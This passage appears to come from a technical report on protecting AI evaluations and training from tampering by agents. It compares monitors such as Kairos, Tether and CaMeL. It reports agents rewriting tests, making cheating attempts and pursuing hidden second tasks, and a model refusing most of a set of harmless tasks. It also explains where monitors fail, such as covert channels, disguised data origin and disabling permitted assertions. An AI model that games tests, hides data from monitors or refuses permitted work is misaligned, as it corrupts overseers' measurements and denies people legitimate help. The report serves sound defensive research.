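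How much realism a test needs depends on what its score should predict. An agent can fix a faulty calculation offline, so a sealed version of the 40-test example may predict that kind of work well, but it would be a poor guide to whether the agent can deploy a service and keep it running. In safety testing before release, sealing can make a model look less capable than it will be with ordinary access, and underestimating capability is more dangerous there than overestimating it.

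Protection can also change which ability a test measures. When Foerster and colleagues had three quite different models operate the computer, the protected agents solved 65% to 68% of the same 60 tasks within five attempts. The planner largely determined the result. A benchmark that used this design would mostly compare planners, even if developers intended to deploy the models without a planner. Kairos and Tether avoid this problem because they don't change how the agent works.

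An artificial test setting can also change an agent's behavior when no protection is in place. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in a version of AgentDojo, and Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect it did so because the benchmark's environment resembles an attack.

Evaluators who only need to protect a scorer can avoid much of this overhead by running the tests outside the agent's workspace and leaving that workspace unrestricted, so they don't have to judge every command. The protections in Thaman's experiment, for example, had little effect on honest work. But moving the scorer doesn't stop an agent from finding answers online, so evaluators still have to weigh the usefulness of web access against that risk.

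### Detecting tampering instead of preventing it

Some evaluators may prefer a weaker boundary and look for tampering afterwards. This keeps the test realistic and avoids blocking many honest runs to stop a few bad ones. If one run in 1,000 involved tampering and a monitor blocked 4.7% of honest runs, it would block about 47 honest runs for each run with tampering. Reviewers can instead read suspicious logs carefully and discard false scores before anyone uses them. CAISI partly takes this approach in its cybersecurity evaluations.

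Evaluators need some detection even with a strong boundary, because no monitor based on formal rules can judge runs that require understanding the content, for example to recognize harmful code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that these make up 28.2% of runs on one of their benchmarks and 22.1% on the other.

Relying on detection means catching tampering after it has spoiled the score. Throwing out the run doesn't reveal whether the agent could have done the task honestly, which is why METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts. Detection also can't undo harm to outside systems, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

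In training, a detector has to catch tampering before the reward changes the model, and penalties from an imperfect detector may not be enough, as the experiment with the small Qwen model showed. The objection is therefore strong for training and for agents that can reach real systems, but weaker for offline benchmarks, where evaluators can fix the flaw and rerun the task.

Kairos is a partial compromise because it can collect evidence before an action becomes permanent. It can then discard a file change, but it can't make the agent forget answers it has already read.

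### When the agent itself is the adversary

CaMeL relies on an honest planner. Separating the planner from untrusted data wouldn't stop it from writing tampering into its program to raise its score. The interpreter would still apply any policies on tool calls, but CaMeL's 0.2% attack rate doesn't measure how well those policies would prevent such tampering.

Dongol's formal account of prompt injection makes the same assumption. It compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. An agent that always pays a stranger as well as the right person, regardless of what the invoice says, passes because no attacker caused the second payment. Dongol classes this as a bug, not a vulnerability. By the same reasoning, an agent whose plan always included rewriting the 40 tests would pass.

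Some of Kairos's guarantees hold even if the agent is hostile. As long as the virtual machine and the monitor work correctly, every outside action goes through the monitor, none becomes permanent before the monitor releases it, and refused actions have no outside effect. These guarantees don't cover covert channels. Decisions about what to release depend on recognizing where data came from, and Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise the data's origin. The 2.7% attack rate therefore doesn't apply to an agent that encodes a secret before sending it.

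Tether's results carry over best, because Sistla and colleagues assume that the agent may issue any command and knows the whole policy. Many of their harmful runs came from agents pursuing a hidden second task. The guarantee still depends on the kernel and on Tether's reconstruction of what each command did. For the 40 tests, Tether could stop the agent from changing the test files, but it would also let the agent disable an assertion in the faulty program, because edits to that program are permitted.

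These monitors should add a similar amount of time for a hostile agent, since they check the same operations whatever the motive. The figures for honest work apply less well to that case. Without the assumption that agents leave data undisguised, Kairos would have to treat everything an agent did after reading untrusted content as suspect. Hempel and colleagues expect this to hold up nearly every later action, so protection against a hostile agent would probably disrupt honest work far more than their 85.1% suggests.
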